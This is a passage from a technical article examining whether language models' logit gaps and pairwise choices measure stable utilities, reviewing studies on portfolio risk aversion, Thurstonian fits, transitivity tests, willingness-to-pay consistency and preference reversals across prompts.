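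Even then, the logits are only one of many solutions. Adding a constant to every logit at one position leaves the probabilities the same but changes the rewards of individual tokens. *LC-ERD* (2026) therefore goes too far when it concludes from the same argument that the logits and the Q-values are identical. Li and colleagues are more careful, acknowledging that many reward functions explain the same behaviour and proving a limit only on errors in comparing two answers to the same prompt.

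In their experiments, the endogenous reward picked the better of two answers 70.2% of the time on RM-Bench, against 70.1% for the best of four reward models trained on human preferences. But they took the reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model already tuned to follow instructions, so pretraining alone may not explain the result. RM-Bench also checks only which answer gets the higher reward, so it provides no evidence about the size of the difference.

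The rewards also depend heavily on the prompt. The endogenous reward matched academic preferences 77% of the time with instructions to judge as an academic, but only 32% of the time with instructions suited to literature and art.

Li and colleagues also trained a mathematics model with its own endogenous reward, using a λ of 0.01, and its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The reward difference between two answers is their starting log-odds. If α is 1 and the KL penalty refers to the same starting model, the log-odds at the optimum are therefore 1 + 1/0.01 = 101 times as large, and the order of the answers stays the same. The higher scores suggest that the solutions to which the model already gave higher probability were more often correct, but a gap that grows from 0.1 to 10.1 contains no new information about how much better one answer is than the other.

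## What happened when logits were read directly as utilities?

A developer can make a model's logit gaps larger just by lowering the KL coefficient, so two models that make similar tradeoffs may have very different gaps. In June 2026, Buchanan and Foster tried to separate the tradeoffs from the size of the gaps by having twelve models choose between investment portfolios and treating the logits as utilities. They estimated how each model trades return against risk and how many logits correspond to one unit of value.

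### The portfolio task

Each prompt described two portfolios by expected return and standard deviation and asked for a single-letter answer. Returns ran from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%, which allows 170 portfolios and more than 14,000 pairs. Seven of the models have open weights: two each from Gemma, Llama and Qwen, and Mistral AI's Ministral 3. The other five are the commercial models GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For these, Buchanan and Foster mostly asked each question 20 to 50 times at temperature 1 and counted the answers.

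They showed every pair used for the estimates in both orders and took half the difference between the two logit gaps, to cancel the effect of position. For Qwen 3 (14B), listing a portfolio first shifted the gap by an average of 1.4 logits in its favour, enough to turn an even choice into odds of 4 to 1. The effect also varies with the portfolios on offer. For Qwen 3 (8B), it averaged 0.3 logits in favour of the first option in one sample of pairs and 1.0 against it in another. Using both orders handles this variation because it corrects each pair separately, whereas subtracting one average bias from every gap would not.

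The estimates then depend on the two assumptions introduced earlier: the logit equals κV + ζ, with the same κ in every prompt, and a portfolio's value is V = μ − βR, with μ the expected return in per cent and R the average squared return. Together they imply

corrected gap = κ(Δμ − βΔR)

where Δ stands for portfolio A's figure minus portfolio B's. This is a linear regression. The slope on Δμ gives κ, and dividing the slope on ΔR by −κ gives β. Because V counts a percentage point of expected return as one unit, κ is the number of logits per percentage point when R stays the same.

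A positive β means that the model is averse to risk, and all twelve estimates were positive. They ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. To see what that means in practice, we need the exchange rate between return and standard deviation. It depends on the starting point, because V isn't linear in either. In such cases one has to divide the effect of one attribute on utility by the effect of the other, as Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, explains for travel time and travel cost. Here that gives

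2βσ / (1 − 2βμ)

where σ is the standard deviation. Starting from a portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation, one more point of standard deviation takes about 0.2 points of extra return to offset for Qwen 3 (8B), and about 0.9 for Ministral 3.

### Which rules of choice held

Before interpreting these numbers, Buchanan and Foster checked whether the models' choices were orderly enough to be described by a utility function. They used six diagnostics, each scored from 0 to 1. In the table, one portfolio "dominates" another if it has a higher expected return and less risk.

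| Diagnostic | What a score of 1 requires | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All probability goes to the listed labels | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Monotonicity | The dominant portfolio is always the likelier choice | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | On a path from a worse portfolio to a better one, the gap to a portfolio ranked between them crosses zero | 1.000 | 1.000 |
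| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios get equal probability | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a dominated third portfolio leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.122 | 0.920 |

After the correction for position, no model favoured a dominated portfolio. Preference cycles were rare. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest transitivity score, 0.857, but its probabilities come from 25 answers per prompt, so some of its cycles may be due to sampling error. The lowest score among the open-weight models, which have no such error, was 0.957.

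These are real successes, but some of the tests are easy. A model can identify a dominant portfolio by comparing returns and standard deviations separately, without weighing one against the other. The continuity test checks that the gap changes sign somewhere between a portfolio the model ranks above the reference and one it ranks below, so a failure would be surprising.

Monotonicity, transitivity and continuity also depend only on the signs of the gaps, so cubing every corrected gap would leave all three scores unchanged. The models did badly only on reflexivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, which depend on the size of a gap. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' ordering of portfolios is relatively stable but the intensity of their preferences is not.

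### Identical options with unequal scores

In the reflexivity test, both labels described the same portfolio. A model whose choice depended only on the portfolios would split its probability evenly between them. A 90%–10% split would score 0.2. Llama 3.1 (8B) came closest to an even split, with an average score of 0.836, while seven of the twelve models scored below 0.02. Qwen 3 (14B) scored about 0.001, which corresponds to a gap of more than 7 between the two labels' logits.

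Buchanan and Foster argue that this has no economic consequence, because an investor gets the same portfolio whichever label the model picks. That is true of identical portfolios, but their appendix shows that position also decides some choices between different ones. They counted how often each open-weight model picked the same slot in both orders, and so a different portfolio each time. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio dominated. It did happen where a user most needs to know what the model prefers, in 14% of comparisons that traded higher return against higher risk and in 42% of those designed to offer two portfolios of equal utility.

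### The effect of a third option nobody should want

In the test of irrelevant alternatives, the prompt first offered portfolios A and B, and then added a portfolio C that both of them dominate. C gives no good reason for the odds between A and B to change, because it should take almost no share from either. A near-copy of one option can be a good reason, since a second bicycle should take share from the first bicycle but not from the pony.

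The index for each comparison is

2 / (1 + exp(|shift|))

where the shift is the change in the log-odds of A over B. Gemma 4 had the lowest average, 0.122, which corresponds to a shift of about 2.7. A shift of that size turns an even choice into odds of 15 to 1. Llama 3.1 (8B) had the highest, 0.920, which corresponds to a shift of only 0.16. The average shifts must be at least this large, because a few comparisons with small shifts can hold up the average index even when the others have very large ones.

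*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports the same kind of dependence in a commercial model that returns a probability for each option. Adding another answer typically shifted the log-odds between two existing answers by 0.20 to 0.52.

Measured in percentage points of return, the extra option changed Llama 3.1 (8B)'s valuation more than Gemma 4's, although Llama's shift in logits, which the index measures, was much smaller. A percentage point of return corresponds to 1.482 logits in Gemma 4 but only 0.039 in Llama 3.1 (8B). Dividing each model's shift by this conversion rate, κ, gives a change of about 1.8 percentage points for Gemma 4 and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 (8B). Gemma 4's converted shift is the smallest of the seven open-weight models.

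The reflexivity index has the same problem. Buchanan and Foster note that models with strong position bias also tend to have the odds that change most when C appears, and suggest that the two sensitivities are related. They may be, but a small κ improves a model's score on both tests, so some of the correlation could come from scale alone.

### How much the scale factor moves

The estimates of κ and β for the open-weight models come from three wordings of the prompt and two samples of portfolio pairs. The standard sample was chosen to make the estimates precise, which favours pairs with large differences in return and risk. The other was drawn at random from the same grid. Both samples leave out pairs in which one portfolio dominates the other.

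| Model | κ: standard | κ: two other wordings | κ: random pairs | β: standard | β: two other wordings | β: random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.482 | 1.161, 1.467 | 2.027 | 0.0045 | 0.0044, 0.0050 | 0.0047 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.632 | 0.507, 0.598 | 0.873 | 0.0033 | 0.0039, 0.0021 | 0.0030 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.311 | 0.326, 0.186 | 0.457 | 0.0031 | 0.0033, 0.0036 | 0.0031 |
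| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.249 | 0.236, 0.330 | 0.335 | 0.0079 | 0.0065, 0.0051 | 0.0080 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.162 | 0.149, 0.194 | 0.202 | 0.0048 | 0.0050, 0.0032 | 0.0051 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.098 | 0.115, 0.111 | 0.129 | 0.0114 | 0.0043, 0.0043 | 0.0100 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.039 | 0.020, 0.030 | 0.041 | 0.0091 | 0.00015, 0.0058 | 0.0096 |

Across models, κ varies by a factor of 38 and β by a factor of less than four. The commercial models fall within both ranges, and their κ values run from 0.284 (Claude 4.6 Sonnet) to 1.044 (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite).

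Changing the prompt's wording can also change κ substantially. The standard prompt tells Qwen 3 (8B) that it has two options and should choose the portfolio it prefers. When the prompt instead told the model that it was comparing two portfolios and should select one, κ fell from 0.311 to 0.186. A gap of 1 logit would correspond to 3.2 percentage points of return under the first wording and 5.4 under the second.

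The choice of portfolio pairs affects κ even when the wording stays the same. For Gemma 4, κ rose from 1.48 in the standard sample to 2.03 in the random one, and it also rose for the other six models. This is probably because logit gaps grow less than proportionally with differences in value, so pairs that are far apart in value give fewer logits per percentage point. If so, a gap of 6 represents more than twice the difference in value of a gap of 3, even within one model and one prompt format. Helzner mentions a similar warning from research on human choice under risk, where Wilcox argued in 2011 that such scales can't be compared across contexts unless the researcher first normalises utility within each one.

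The formula accounts for 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' corrected gaps in the standard sample, but only 48% to 71% in the random sample of pairs. Part of this drop is expected, because a straight line usually explains a larger share of the variation when the differences are large.

### Does a larger κ mean caring more?

If two options had the same R but one returned an extra percentage point, Gemma 4 would choose the higher return 81% of the time at temperature 1, and Llama 3.1 (8B) only 51% of the time. Gemma 4 may have a much stronger preference for return, or both models may value the extra point equally and Llama's choices may be noisier.

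Their choices can't settle this, because doubling the values has the same effect as halving the noise. Hess explains that a researcher can either fix the size of the noise and estimate a weight for every attribute, or fix one attribute's weight and estimate the scale. Buchanan and Foster's formula takes the second approach. V gives return a weight of 1 in every model, so all differences in responsiveness show up in κ. If we fixed κ at 1 instead, return would have a weight of 1.482 for Gemma 4 and 0.039 for Llama, and the predicted choices would be the same.

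Sampling both models at temperature 1 doesn't make their logits comparable, because training also affects the scale. Llama's logits might be close together because people disagreed about such portfolios in its training text, and Gemma 4's might be far apart because its developer used a smaller KL coefficient.

### Is the exchange rate any steadier?

The scale cancels from β, so we might expect β to stay the same when κ changes. β was nearly the same in the two samples of pairs. In every open-weight model, it changed by a smaller percentage than κ. The largest change in β was 12%, while κ rose by as much as 47%.

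The results are much worse across wordings. Between each model's highest and lowest estimates, β varied less than κ for only two of the seven models, Qwen 3 (8B) and Gemma 4. For Ministral 3, β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 under both alternative wordings. For Llama 3.1 (8B), it fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015 when the prompt listed the same figures in a compact format, a change from strong risk aversion to near indifference to risk. Llama's standard estimate comes from only the 200 pairs that passed a filter, but all 680 random pairs gave nearly the same value, so the small sample doesn't explain the fall.

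The two slopes in the regression show whether a change in wording altered the scale or the tradeoff. When the neutral wording lowered κ for Qwen 3 (8B), the weight on return fell by 40% and the weight on risk by 30%, so the exchange rate barely moved. With the compact wording, Ministral 3's weight on return rose by 18% while its weight on risk fell by more than half, which rescaling alone cannot produce. The estimates for Ministral 3 imply that it would prefer a portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation to one with a 15% return and a 40% standard deviation under the standard wording, but would prefer the riskier portfolio under either of the other wordings.

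Taking a ratio therefore removes the arbitrary unit but can't create a stable preference where the model lacks one. Anyone measuring what Ministral 3 would give up to avoid risk has to specify the question's wording or average over many wordings.

### Training one preference at three scales

Buchanan and Foster also trained versions of Llama 3.1 (8B) to have a risk attitude they had chosen in advance. The main part of the loss penalised the distance between the model's gap and a target:

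target gap = κ(Δμ − β*ΔR)

β* is the chosen level of risk aversion. The willingness-to-pay loss described earlier specified how far a gap should move from its starting point, whereas this one specifies the gap itself. Further penalties discouraged the model from favouring a label, from giving probability to other tokens and from changing its odds when a dominated option appeared.

With a target of 0.0001, which is close to indifference to risk, the estimate on new pairs was 0.000087. With a target of 0.0045, it was 0.00456. Both estimates are close, but given the reported standard errors of 0.000003 and 0.000017, the targets fall just outside the 95% confidence intervals, not within them as the article states. The result shows that the method can recover a known preference when the logits follow the formula, but not that they follow it in a model without this training.

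The runs at different scales say more about the size of gaps. For the nearly risk-neutral target, Buchanan and Foster trained three otherwise identical models with κ set to 1, 2 and 4:

| Target κ | Estimated κ | Probability of taking one extra point of return | Index for irrelevant alternatives | Smallest average shift in logits | Same shift in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.001 | 0.73 | 0.948 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
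| 2 | 2.003 | 0.88 | 0.857 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 3.991 | 0.98 | 0.496 | 1.11 | 0.28 |

All three runs had the same target for how much return to give up for less risk, but the logit gaps in the last are four times as large as those in the first. If those gaps measured strength of preference, the trainers would have made the model care four times as much by changing one number in the loss. They chose that number because their usual procedure would have set a scale so small that the training signal was lost to rounding error. They report β only for the run with κ at 1. For the other two, the evidence that the tradeoff stayed the same is the shared target and how accurately training reached each κ.

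The model with a κ of 4 chooses the extra point of return more reliably, but this doesn't show that it has a stronger preference, because sampling from it at temperature 4 would bring the probability of that choice back to 0.73.

Buchanan and Foster conclude that larger scales make a model's odds more sensitive to a dominated third option, as the falling index suggests. The shift in logits is about eleven times as large at a κ of 4 as at a κ of 1. The scale itself accounts for a factor of four, so the shift is less than three times as large when converted to points of return.

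### Larger gaps for clearer choices

The best evidence for reading gap size as strength of preference comes from comparing types of menu. Across the open-weight models, the corrected gap averaged 6.1 logits when one portfolio dominated, 4.2 when higher return came with higher risk, and 1.8 when the portfolios were meant to have equal utility. Position decided more choices as the gaps got smaller. Buchanan and Foster interpret this as showing that position matters most when preferences are weak.

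The pattern fits that reading, but it also fits the view that logit gaps reflect how easy two options are to compare. A dominant portfolio is better on both return and risk, so it is easy to recognise as better even when the improvement is small, as with the trip to Paris plus an extra dollar. Dominance also tends to increase the difference in value, because the advantages in return and risk add up, whereas in a tradeoff an advantage in one is partly offset by a disadvantage in the other. This makes the two explanations hard to separate here.

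A matched comparison could test whether logit gaps measure only value or also ease of comparison. Take a portfolio with a 10% return and a 20% standard deviation. By Gemma 4's estimated β, a portfolio with an 11% return and a 15% standard deviation is better by about 1.7 points of return, and one with an 18% return and a 40% standard deviation is better by about 1.6. If the gaps measure only value, both should be about 2.5 logits in favour of the alternative. If they also measure ease of comparison, the gap should be larger for the first alternative, which has both a higher return and a lower standard deviation than the original. Averages over whole types of menu don't test this, and they give most weight to models with a large κ.

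The average gap of 1.8 for portfolios of equal utility also needs explaining, because the formula predicts a gap of zero when the values are exactly equal. The quadratic formula may only approximate the models' valuations, or the level of risk aversion used to match the portfolios may have been wrong for some models.

### One token and one kind of decision

Buchanan and Foster confine their claims to single-token answers and choices between portfolios. People's attitudes to risk often differ across areas of life, so a model's β for investments may be a poor guide to how it treats medical risks or travel plans. None of the twelve models is a reasoning model, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

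They ran a small check in which four of the open-weight models explained their reasoning before choosing. Position bias and κ increased in all four. For Llama 3.1 (8B), position bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 logits. The effect on risk aversion was mixed, with β falling by more than 40% for Llama 3.1 (8B) and Ministral 3 and rising by about a quarter for Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 (8B).

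## Do a model's choices fit a single scale?

Two portfolios differ in only two numbers, so one formula can describe much of how a model chooses between them. It is less obvious that a free kayak, a national carbon tax and an asteroid impact would all fit on one scale. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to fit such a scale to models' choices among 500 outcomes, and concluded that large language models have coherent values.

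### Five hundred outcomes

"Utility Engineering" tested 18 open-weight models and 5 commercial ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each prompt described two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, A or B. Each pair appeared in both orders, and most experiments ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1. If a model answered "A" in both orders, averaging turned its answers into an even split, which the paper interprets as indifference. Averaging over the two orders made the fitted utilities much better at predicting choices left out of the fit.

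Since 500 outcomes make almost 125,000 pairs, they asked about only some of the pairs. They started with a random selection, fitted utilities to the answers, and then added pairs of rarely compared outcomes whose fitted utilities were close.

The fit was a Thurstonian model, in which each outcome's utility follows a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ²:

P(x, y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

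Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model chooses x 84% of the time. Like the moderate utility model, this formula divides a difference in value by a distance, here the square root of the summed variances.

Mazeika and colleagues checked how often the language model usually chose the outcome with the higher mean utility. The match improved steadily with model size. Larger models also gave more decisive answers and had fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. For the largest, the probability that three random outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%. A linear formula could estimate the means and variances from a model's internal activations, and in larger models these estimates predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities.

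They also asked questions that models could answer in their own words, such as which painting from a Boston museum to save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, compared with 37% for Llama 3.1 (8B).

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting with seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. They fitted each model separately for four kinds of outcome: saving people of various religions, saving people of various countries, saving animals, and adopting political policies. Over the 28 fits, the utilities predicted the winner of held-out pairs with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889. Some of these pairs were probably easy, because the outcomes about saving lives also state how many would be saved. But accuracy still averaged 0.921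 for the policies, which involve no such numbers.

### Why accuracy says little about size

The Thurstonian formula gives x a probability above one half exactly when x has the higher mean. Accuracy at predicting winners therefore depends only on the order of the means. Zhou and Ackerman would still have found an accuracy of 0.944 if they had cubed every fitted mean, because cubing preserves the order. Mazeika and colleagues note that preferences fix a utility function only up to a monotonic transformation, as the ordinalists argued.

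The choice frequencies used in the fit give some information about the size of a preference, but they give the least when the model is decisive. If it chooses x in all 20 of 20 independent answers, the difference in means could easily be anywhere from about 1.1 to 5 standard deviations of the noise. Larger models answer more decisively, so their choices give better evidence about order but often worse evidence about size. Choosing pairs of options that lie close together, as Mazeika and colleagues did, helps, but the estimated sizes then depend on the assumption that the noise is normal.

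High correlations between fits don't show that a model's choices fit a single scale either, because two sets of values can be highly correlated but spaced differently. Mazeika and colleagues report that the means they fitted at different temperatures correlated above 0.99. The whole numbers from 1 to 10 also correlate above 0.99 with their own values raised to the power 1.5, although the whole numbers are evenly spaced and the last gap between the raised values is about 2.5 times the first.

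A similar limit applies to an older kind of test, in which a model divides a budget between goods at various prices. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 out of 1 on an index of consistency with utility maximisation. But Andrews points out that many different utility functions can explain the same finite set of choices.

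### The lottery test

The strongest evidence in *Utility Engineering* that the sizes of the utilities are meaningful comes from lotteries. Mazeika and colleagues added options such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices. They then compared each lottery's utility with the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $100 a utility of 1, this lottery should have a utility of 0.5. Unlike accuracy at predicting which option the model chooses, this test depends on the spacing of the utilities.

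The average error shrank as models became more capable. It also shrank for events whose probabilities the prompt didn't state. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average utility of the individual candidates winning.

However, a small error supports a cardinal scale only to the extent that it falls well below what a correct ranking already guarantees. A model that merely ranks the coin flip somewhere between $0 and $100 can't be wrong by more than 0.5, and one that placed it at random between them would be wrong by 0.25 on average. Andrews also cites a 2026 test by Tak and colleagues, who found widespread violations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms in language models, though fewer when the models reasoned longer. A model that violates the independence axiom has no lottery-based utility to measure, however small its average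 error is.

### Strong stochastic transitivity

Suppose x usually beats y, and y usually beats z. In a Fechnerian model, x must then beat z at least as reliably as in either of those pairs, because the differences in utility add up. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity:

P(x, z) ≥ max(P(x, y), P(y, z)) whenever P(x, y) and P(y, z) are both at least 1/2

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this condition in seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which US city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, an experiment that asked people about such dilemmas. The models saw every pair in both orders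 and in four wordings.

For each triple, they measured how far P(x, z) fell below the required value, counting zero if it didn't, and averaged these shortfalls. Sampling error alone produces some shortfall. To estimate how much, they fitted a curve that converts the difference between two items' average win rates into the probability of choosing one over the other. The curve could take any shape that never falls. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it.

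The real shortfall was larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case, and it was still larger within a single wording and order. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 (35B) on cities to about 9 points for OLMo 3 (7B) on the Moral Machine, and was mostly below 5 points. The departures from a single scale are therefore systematic, but many are small.

GPT-OSS (20B)'s choices among three people formed a cycle, which is a more serious failure to fit a single scale. It tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

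### What the test rejects

Chawla and colleagues write that no single utility, however noisy, can explain these choices. Their test rules out something narrower, namely one score per item combined with noise that has the same distribution for every item. A Thurstonian model with a separate variance for each item can violate strong stochastic transitivity too. Suppose A, B and C have means of 3, 2 and 0, and variances of 8, 1 and 1:

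| Choice | Difference in means | Standard deviation of the difference | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 3 | 63% |
| B over C | 2 | 1.41 | 92% |
| A over C | 3 | 3 | 84% |

The condition requires A to beat C at least 92% of the time, but A wins only 84% because its variance is large. Each item still has one mean, and the means still rank the items. So the result doesn't refute the kind of model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted.

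A violation of strong stochastic transitivity counts against reading the log-odds of every pair as a difference in value. That reading requires a Fechnerian model, and all Fechnerian models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, whatever their link function. In the table, the log-odds are 2.5 for B over C and only 1.7 for A over C, although the difference in means is larger between A and C.

The cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman is harder to fit to a single scale. In a Thurstonian model, the outcome with the higher mean wins more than half the time whatever the variances, so separate variances can't produce a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues found few cycles in their largest models, which are bigger than most of those Chawla and colleagues tested, so model size may explain part of the difference.

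Option labels may also have contributed to the excess. In their published algorithm, Chawla and colleagues draw two random letters as labels for each pair and keep them for all of that pair's comparisons. If a model favours some letters, the results for individual pairs would shift in ways that no single ranking predicts. They checked the effects of wording and order separately, but not the effect of particular letters.

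### Several rankings at once

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's choices combine several rankings, each consistent in itself, which can produce a cycle as in Condorcet's paradox. In their mixture model, each comparison first selects one of up to five sets of scores. With some probability the choice is then a fair coin flip, and otherwise it follows Luce's rule:

P(x, y) = Σ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(−(θₖ(x) − θₖ(y))))]

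Here πₖ is the probability of selecting set k, αₖ is the probability of a coin flip within set k, and θₖ(x) is the score set k gives x.

They tested the model on pairs left out of the fit. In most cases, it predicted the choices in these pairs at least as well as a single set of scores did. The improvement was largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent for cities and jokes.

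The sets of scores don't always look like competing values. On the city task, DeepSeek-R1 (14B) had one set that ranked Denver 41st among the 50 cities and two less common sets that ranked it third, almost level with New York. Chawla and colleagues call this pattern structured confusion. The model presumably has no competing values about Denver's population, so a mixture of rankings can reflect patchy knowledge as well as conflicting preferences.

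The mixture also doesn't account for every violation. Gemma 4 (31B)'s choices on the Moral Machine failed the transitivity test, yet the fitted mixture had only one set of scores. A single set of scores with coin flips can't violate the condition, so something else must be responsible. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could produce patterns like those of a mixture, and they didn't compare their model with a Thurstonian one, which has a separate variance for each item. Their data therefore favour several rankings over one ranking with uniform noise, but not necessarily over the Thurstonian model.

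If the model's choices come from a mixture of different sets of scores, the pooled log-odds don't measure a difference on any one scale. Suppose one set of scores favours A by 4 and another, equally common, favours B by 2. The average difference is 1 in favour of A, but the model chooses A only 55% of the time, which gives log-odds of about 0.2.

### Judging what someone would pay

A researcher can also ask a model directly how strong a preference is. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a short description of what a user wants and asked for dollar amounts. The answers are the models' estimates of the user's preferences, not their own preferences, but they still show whether a model's judgments of value fit a single scale.

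Some prompts asked for the most the user would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. Others showed two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. Suppose a model answers that the user would pay up to $300 for room X, listed at $200, and up to $380 for room Y, listed at $250. Room X is then priced $100 below its value to the user and room Y $130 below, so the price of Y would have to rise by $30 to make the user indifferent. If the model answers $80 instead, no single set of dollar values fits all three answers.

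Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and looked for the dollar values that best explained the averages. They let each item have any value, so a poor fit can't come from a wrong formula for combining features. But they assumed that paying a dollar more always lowers an offer's value by a dollar. The first three columns of figures show the remaining error relative to typical prices. The last two compare the two kinds of question on 48 pairs of offers, counting only disagreements too large to be sampling error.

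| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Amounts disagree | Preferred offer reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 65% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 88% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 (27B) | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 42% | 2.1% |

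The two kinds of question often gave different answers about how much better one offer was, but seldom clearly different answers about which was better. GPT-5.5 is the most striking example. Its amounts differed in 83% of the 48 comparisons, but its preference clearly reversed in only one. Ford and colleagues make the same distinction in their theory, noting that a consistent ranking doesn't guarantee consistent dollar amounts.

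The errors for flights and apartments are small partly because the test was easier. Those fits had about two questions per adjustable value, while the hotel fits had nearly eight. Qwen's rate of disagreement was low despite its large error for hotels, probably because its answers varied so much that fewer differences could be distinguished from noise.

People also give inconsistent answers about what they would pay. Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, so their results don't show that models are less consistent than the people whose preferences they judge.

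### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

An 80% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $40 are both worth $8 on average. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose the safer kind of gamble but ask a higher selling price for the riskier kind. If both answers came from one utility scale, people would ask the higher price for the gamble they chose.

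Recent language models show the same reversal. Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 often choose the safer gamble in one session and put a higher price on the riskier one in another. With the lowest reasoning settings, about 39% of randomly matched choices and prices show this mismatch, and about 10% show the opposite one. With the highest settings, the figures fall to about 25% and 5%. Random variation in the answers would produce some mismatches, but it doesn't readily explain why this one is so much more common than its opposite. One possible explanation is that models pay more attention to the size of the prize when asked for a price, and to the chance of winning when asked to choose.

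Here the two methods give different results about which gamble is preferred, as well as by how much. Fitting utilities to choices would tend to rank the safer gamble higher, while fitting them to selling prices would tend to rank the riskier one higher. More data of either kind would increase confidence in that method's ranking without resolving the disagreement.

### What kind of scale is left

For large models and a fixed form of question, the evidence supports a ranking that is reliable when outcomes are far apart and uncertain when they are close. Such a ranking is enough for some numerical claims. If a model ranks saving ten people from one group equally with saving one person from another, that ten-to-one exchange rate doesn't depend on the spacing of the fitted utilities, though it can shift considerably with the wording of the question.

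To say that a language model prefers B to C twice as strongly as A to B, a researcher would have to show that a fit with separate variances, or with several rankings, doesn't explain the same choices with A, B and C spaced differently. She would also need a second method, such as choices among lotteries, to give the same ratio. Lottery errors shrink in larger models, which suggests that these models may come closer to passing such a test. But choices and prices disagree, so she would have to say which method defines the scale.

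## Can gaps be compared across prompts and across models?

A researcher who has fitted a scale to a model's choices may want to apply it to another task or compare it with another model's scale. Either comparison can be wrong if the tradeoffs differ between the two tasks or models, or if the same tradeoffs produce larger logit gaps in one than in the other.

### The same choice in a different job

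Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, gave five models the same choices in five settings. In four settings, they began the prompt with a writing task (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video blog) and, after the options, told the model to reason within that task before picking one. The fifth, neutral setting had no writing task. The models made more than 1.2 million choices in all.

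About half of these choices were among 50 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list, such as receiving $100, saving 100 elephants or preventing one death in Europe. Trhlik and colleagues fitted a separate Thurstonian model to the choices from each setting. The broad order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from pairs of settings. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two settings. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a school essay, it ranked stopping an AI system from copying and modifying itself above preventing a death in six of seven world regions, but it did so for none of the regions in the neutral, news and Reddit settings.

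Exchange rates moved much more. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's mean utility by another's. For each pair of outcomes, they then divided the highest of the five resulting rates by the lowest:

| Model | Highest rate ÷ lowest, median pair | Same, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.69 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 2.15 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 2.33 | 21.6 |
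| Mistral Small 4 | 2.49 | 36.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.68 | 25.4 |

The medians average 2.47. This figure is for the two most extreme of five settings, so moving a model from one setting to another typically produces a smaller change, a factor of about 1.55.

These shifts could come from a change in how the model values "no change", but not from a different scale factor in each setting, which would multiply both utilities and cancel out of the rate. Suppose two outcomes have utilities of 3 and 1, and the model values "no change" 1 unit less in the Reddit setting. Because "no change" is still fixed at zero, the utilities become 4 and 2. The rate falls from 3 to 2, although the gap between the outcomes is still 2. Something like this happened, since Trhlik and colleagues report that Mistral Small 4 strongly disfavoured "no change" in the Reddit setting. The huge shifts in the last column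 probably come from pairs in which one utility is close to zero, so that a small change in it has a large effect on the rate.

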